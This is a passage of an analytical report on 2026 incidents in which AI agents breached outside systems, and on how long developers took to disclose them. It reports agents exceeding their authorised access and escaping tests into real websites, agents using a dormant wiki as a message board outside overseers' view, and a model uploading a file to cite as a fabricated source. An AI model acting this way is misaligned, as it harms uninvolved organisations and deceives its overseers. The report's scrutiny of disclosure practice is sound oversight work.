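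The laws do much less to speed up the reporting of results obtained before release. SecureBio's early warning about GPT-6.2 Astra came under a voluntary arrangement, while a state law would have required only a public summary on launch day. A developer that routinely waited until the legal deadline would report later than one following the best current practice.

Companies also have reasons to keep fewer records. The quarterly summaries cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a developer with fewer written assessments has less to summarise. A developer must follow its published safety policy, but it writes that policy itself and can promise less testing next year. It can also comply with the ban on misleading statements by publishing very little.

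Research on data breaches suggests that this fear is realistic. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators who deal with cyberattacks, and found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from putting findings in writing because victims might use the documents in court. The lawyers worried more about lawsuits than about reporting laws, so the study does not show that a confidential report to a regulator would have the same effect. But it suggests that keeping a record from the public is not enough if a plaintiff can still obtain it.

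A law can counter this by requiring the test and the record as well as the report. The EU requires all three, and the Commission can then ask to see the documents. Starting in 2028, Illinois's auditors may notice missing records, and the FRONTIER Act's assessors would write records that the developer does not control. California and New York rely more on what each company decides to assess, so they are the most likely of the four to receive prompt reports with little in them.

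## How long did disclosure take in the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) repeatedly broke into the systems of organisations uninvolved in their training or testing. Some of these organisations, and the public, learned of the break-ins only months later. The dates help to show how much of the delay was due to contracts and secrecy laws.

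A delay can have four causes. The developer may detect the event late. It may know about the event and be free to disclose it, but choose to investigate first or stay silent. A confidentiality contract may bind the developer or its tester. Or a law may forbid disclosure, for example because officials have classified the finding. The cause matters because a reporting deadline can speed up a developer that is choosing to wait, but it can't help when nobody has noticed an intrusion.

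### The dates

Where only the month of an event is public, the last column gives a range.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer or tester knew | When the affected party or a government heard | When the public heard | Days from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 97 |
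| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's servers | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face found it by 16 July; OpenAI explained it by 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 5 and 10 |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Some weeks before 4 September | European Commission, by 7 September | 4 September, from outside researchers | Unknown |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | 91–120 for the earliest |
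| Google's Gemini in a test by Irregular | May | Unknown | Unknown | About 19 September | About 111–141 |
| OpenAI models in UK AISI's test runs | 25–28 July | Unknown | Unknown | 4–5 August | 7–11 |
| OpenAI agent and the New South Wales government | About a week before 6 October | Unknown | Reportedly within 48 hours | By 6 October | Unknown |
| UK AISI's planned tests of GPT-6 Astra | Before 3 September | Unknown | Unknown | 28 September | At least 25 |

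The Medicare dates are in Australian time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to 10 September, which are 84 days apart, but the first date is in American time and the second is in Australian time. The gap is 83 days in either country's time, from 19 June to 10 September in Australia and from 18 June to 9 September in the United States.

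These cases are not a fair sample, so an average would mean little. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, and most of those incidents have no public timeline. The known cases may be unusually slow, because long delays attract news coverage, or they may be unusually quick, because they exclude intrusions that nobody has found yet. The last row differs from the others because it concerns a planned test in a simulation, with no outside victim to warn.

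### The Medicare portal

The portal, run by the agency Services Australia, holds aggregate statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The OpenAI model that entered it was experimental, and the company did not intend to release it. OpenAI found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face breach led it to review its earlier training and testing.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened after the intrusion, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November at a senator's request. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The government heard about it 83 days after it happened, so late detection explains at most 54 days of the delay. OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least 29 days without telling the government.

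OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained those 29 days to an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. Asked why it had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He called the response "not good enough". By his account, this part of the delay was an internal decision. Although he was describing his own company's motives, he is not reported to have blamed a contract or a law, which would have reflected better on OpenAI.

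The wait did not produce a reliable account. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys). Less than three weeks later, OpenAI publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, as IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports. OpenAI may have learned this in between. If so, a month of investigation had still missed something that the portal's operators needed to know at once so that they could change the credentials.

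The portal stayed online for more than five days after OpenAI's email arrived. The email came in at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, to an address where members of the public can report security problems. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They began to validate the report on Monday, confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September, and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach.

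Other parts of the government heard later. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, about half an hour before shutting the portal down. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. A ministerial adviser had suggested contacting the institute because "we will get asked when they were advised". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's email.

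OpenAI could have avoided some of the delay by telephoning the Signals Directorate, but the government was also slow to triage the incident. Its staff initially rated the impact as low, which probably made informing other agencies seem less urgent.

Secrecy may have played a small part in the final week. Services Australia's head of information security wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A briefing for the minister that day called the incident "classified", though it is unclear whether this meant a formal security classification. Neither could have caused OpenAI's delay, because the company had sent its notice eight days earlier.

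The same review found OpenAI activity on the websites of three other Australian public bodies. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided one of these incidents, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, did not meet its criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". The agents had also tried and failed to get past access controls there. Some organisations would want to hear about a failed attempt, but under that criterion the developer decides whether to tell them.

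Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A government that depends on the developer in this way cannot shorten the delay by itself, at least until it monitors its own systems much better.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, detected the attack on its own. It published a notice on 16 July, five days after the main intrusion began, and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI had told both Hugging Face and the public by the end of 21 July.

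OpenAI therefore took about a day to disclose the incident once it had made the connection, so late detection accounts for nearly all of the delay. But much earlier, in late May, an internal team had seen an agent gain internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after agents disrupted an internal service, but the people leading the response did not understand what the agents had been doing, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation either.

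A team at OpenAI saw the warning in May, about seven weeks before the alert of 19 July. Better alarms alone would not have been enough, because the team needed a way to get the warning to somebody who could stop the tests. OpenAI could not have told Hugging Face in May about a breach that had not yet happened, but it could have prevented the breach.

Hugging Face and OpenAI both disclosed details in stages. In its first notice, Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company was still assessing the effect on customers. It published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and corrected its description of several outside parties' roles on 30 July (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). OpenAI said in late July that its models had affected more outside organisations than it first reported (ThaiCERT, *OpenAI Discloses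 Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026). It gave more details at a security conference on 5 August and published its full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement.

Publishing in stages risks errors, as Hugging Face's corrections show, but it let customers start checking their accounts on 16 July instead of waiting for the reconstruction. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited for a fuller account, and the victim heard nothing for a month. When OpenAI published its report on 26 August, it had known about the breach for at least two weeks and still had not told Australia.

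METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis on the same day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the missed warnings of May and June. This restriction limited what they could tell the public, but nothing suggests that it delayed their report.

### The German wiki and six older cases

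The public learned about a third OpenAI case from outsiders. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI's agents had been using wiki sites as message boards. The company acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

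The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said it had handled Hugging Face as an ordinary security incident, for which companies have established procedures, whereas the wiki incident had looked like a research finding. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

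This again looks like an internal decision, but outsiders can't tell how long it took without knowing when OpenAI's leaders found out. Researchers can reasonably distinguish between an incident and a finding, though that distinction is less convincing to someone whose website is filling up with machine-written messages.

OpenAI also argued that neither it nor the field has a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developer or user intended. No American law required disclosure, but The Next Web replies that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived (Fortune (2026)), so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline, if one applied.

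On 16 September OpenAI published six more reports of misaligned behaviour. It had discovered at least two of the cases on 25 May (114 days before publication), one on 9 July (69 days) and one on 9 August (38 days), according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI admitted that its disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited to combine several cases in one report or add them to a system card, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

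In one of the cases from 25 May, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source. This appears to be an episode that The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and nearly four more to publish it, so the delay came from both late detection and an internal decision. Most of the six cases harmed nobody outside the company. Combining minor findings in one report is defensible, but it becomes dangerous when it delays the disclosure of a serious case.

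### Did contracts or secrecy laws cause any of the delay?

The public evidence does not establish any case where they did, partly because the key dates are missing for the cases where they would be most likely to matter.

Anthropic disclosed its three breaches on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest, which dated from April. It has not named the organisations affected. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that after the Hugging Face breach the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar intrusions into Australian government websites and found none. If a search of that kind also found the three breaches, late detection would explain most of the delay. But the dates when Anthropic found them and told the victims are not public, and it might have kept the names private at the victims' request.

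About four months passed between the incident involving Google's Gemini in May and its public confirmation in September. The test was run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cybersecurity for developers, and such testers normally promise confidentiality. Working with Irregular did not stop OpenAI from disclosing, in a post of 5 August quoted by Willison (2026), that one of Irregular's tests of its models had reached a real website by mistake. Google's contract may have been stricter, or Google may have learned of the incident late or chosen to wait. All three explanations remain possible without the dates on which Google and Irregular found out.

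UK AISI's runs in late July also involved OpenAI models, and OpenAI's post of 5 August made them public within 11 days of the first run. That is one of the shortest gaps in the table, although UK AISI's staff are subject to the Official Secrets Act and so work under stricter secrecy rules than most of the other testers here. It is not known how much of that time passed before UK AISI noticed the problem, or when it told the affected organisation.

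UK AISI's planned tests of GPT-6 Astra are the hardest to interpret. The institute published the results on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out the model. It may have given OpenAI its findings well before the release, so the publication date is weak evidence of whether the warning was timely. SecureBio, for example, warned OpenAI about GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks before finishing its report. UK AISI could have spent the time after release writing and checking its report, waiting for OpenAI to review it, or deciding what was safe to publish. There is no public evidence about which of these happened.

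Public cases undercount the delays caused by contracts and secrecy laws, because a nondisclosure agreement that delays a warning also tends to hide the fact that there was anything to warn about. Classification hides it even more effectively. A lack of known delays of this kind is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. The public cases can establish only that developers can be slow without such restrictions. OpenAI, for example, took at least 29 days to notify Australia, although no known restriction prevented it from doing so on the first day.

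### Faster notice since September

Along with the six reports, OpenAI published a framework that sets targets for how soon it tells the public about misalignment. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish a case that needs little further work within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. It set no timetable for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify a third party.

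A breach like the one in Australia would probably have gone on the framework's track without a deadline. Two days after OpenAI announced the framework, an aide to the responsible Australian minister asked whether the Medicare breach fell under the six-day or the 12-day target. The answer mattered because the government did not want OpenAI to announce the breach first.

At the October hearing, Kwon promised that OpenAI would now notify the affected party at once, "even with partial information", and work through the facts with them. He also said it was better to reach several parts of a government. As an example, he said real-time monitoring had raised an alarm about another intrusion the week before, and OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

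This is much faster than the 83 days in the Medicare case, mostly because OpenAI detected the problem sooner. It could not have given notice within 48 hours in June because it did not learn of the breach until August. But the new example comes from the company itself, less than two weeks after the scandal broke, when it had every reason to act quickly. It will take more cases, including some that attract no attention, to establish whether the new practice lasts.

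Orr told the committee that Anthropic would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". The Australian government is considering a legal duty to report such incidents, and both companies said they would welcome one. A duty could also specify where to send the notice, which might have saved Services Australia most of the 36 hours before anyone read OpenAI's email. In the United States, OpenAI says it is working on proposals for reporting safety, security and misalignment incidents to the government.

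OpenAI is still searching its records back to November 2025. In the week before the hearing, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review, using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search about 50 petabytes of data. The search may well find more intrusions that are already months old, but OpenAI can still tell the victims on the day it finds them.
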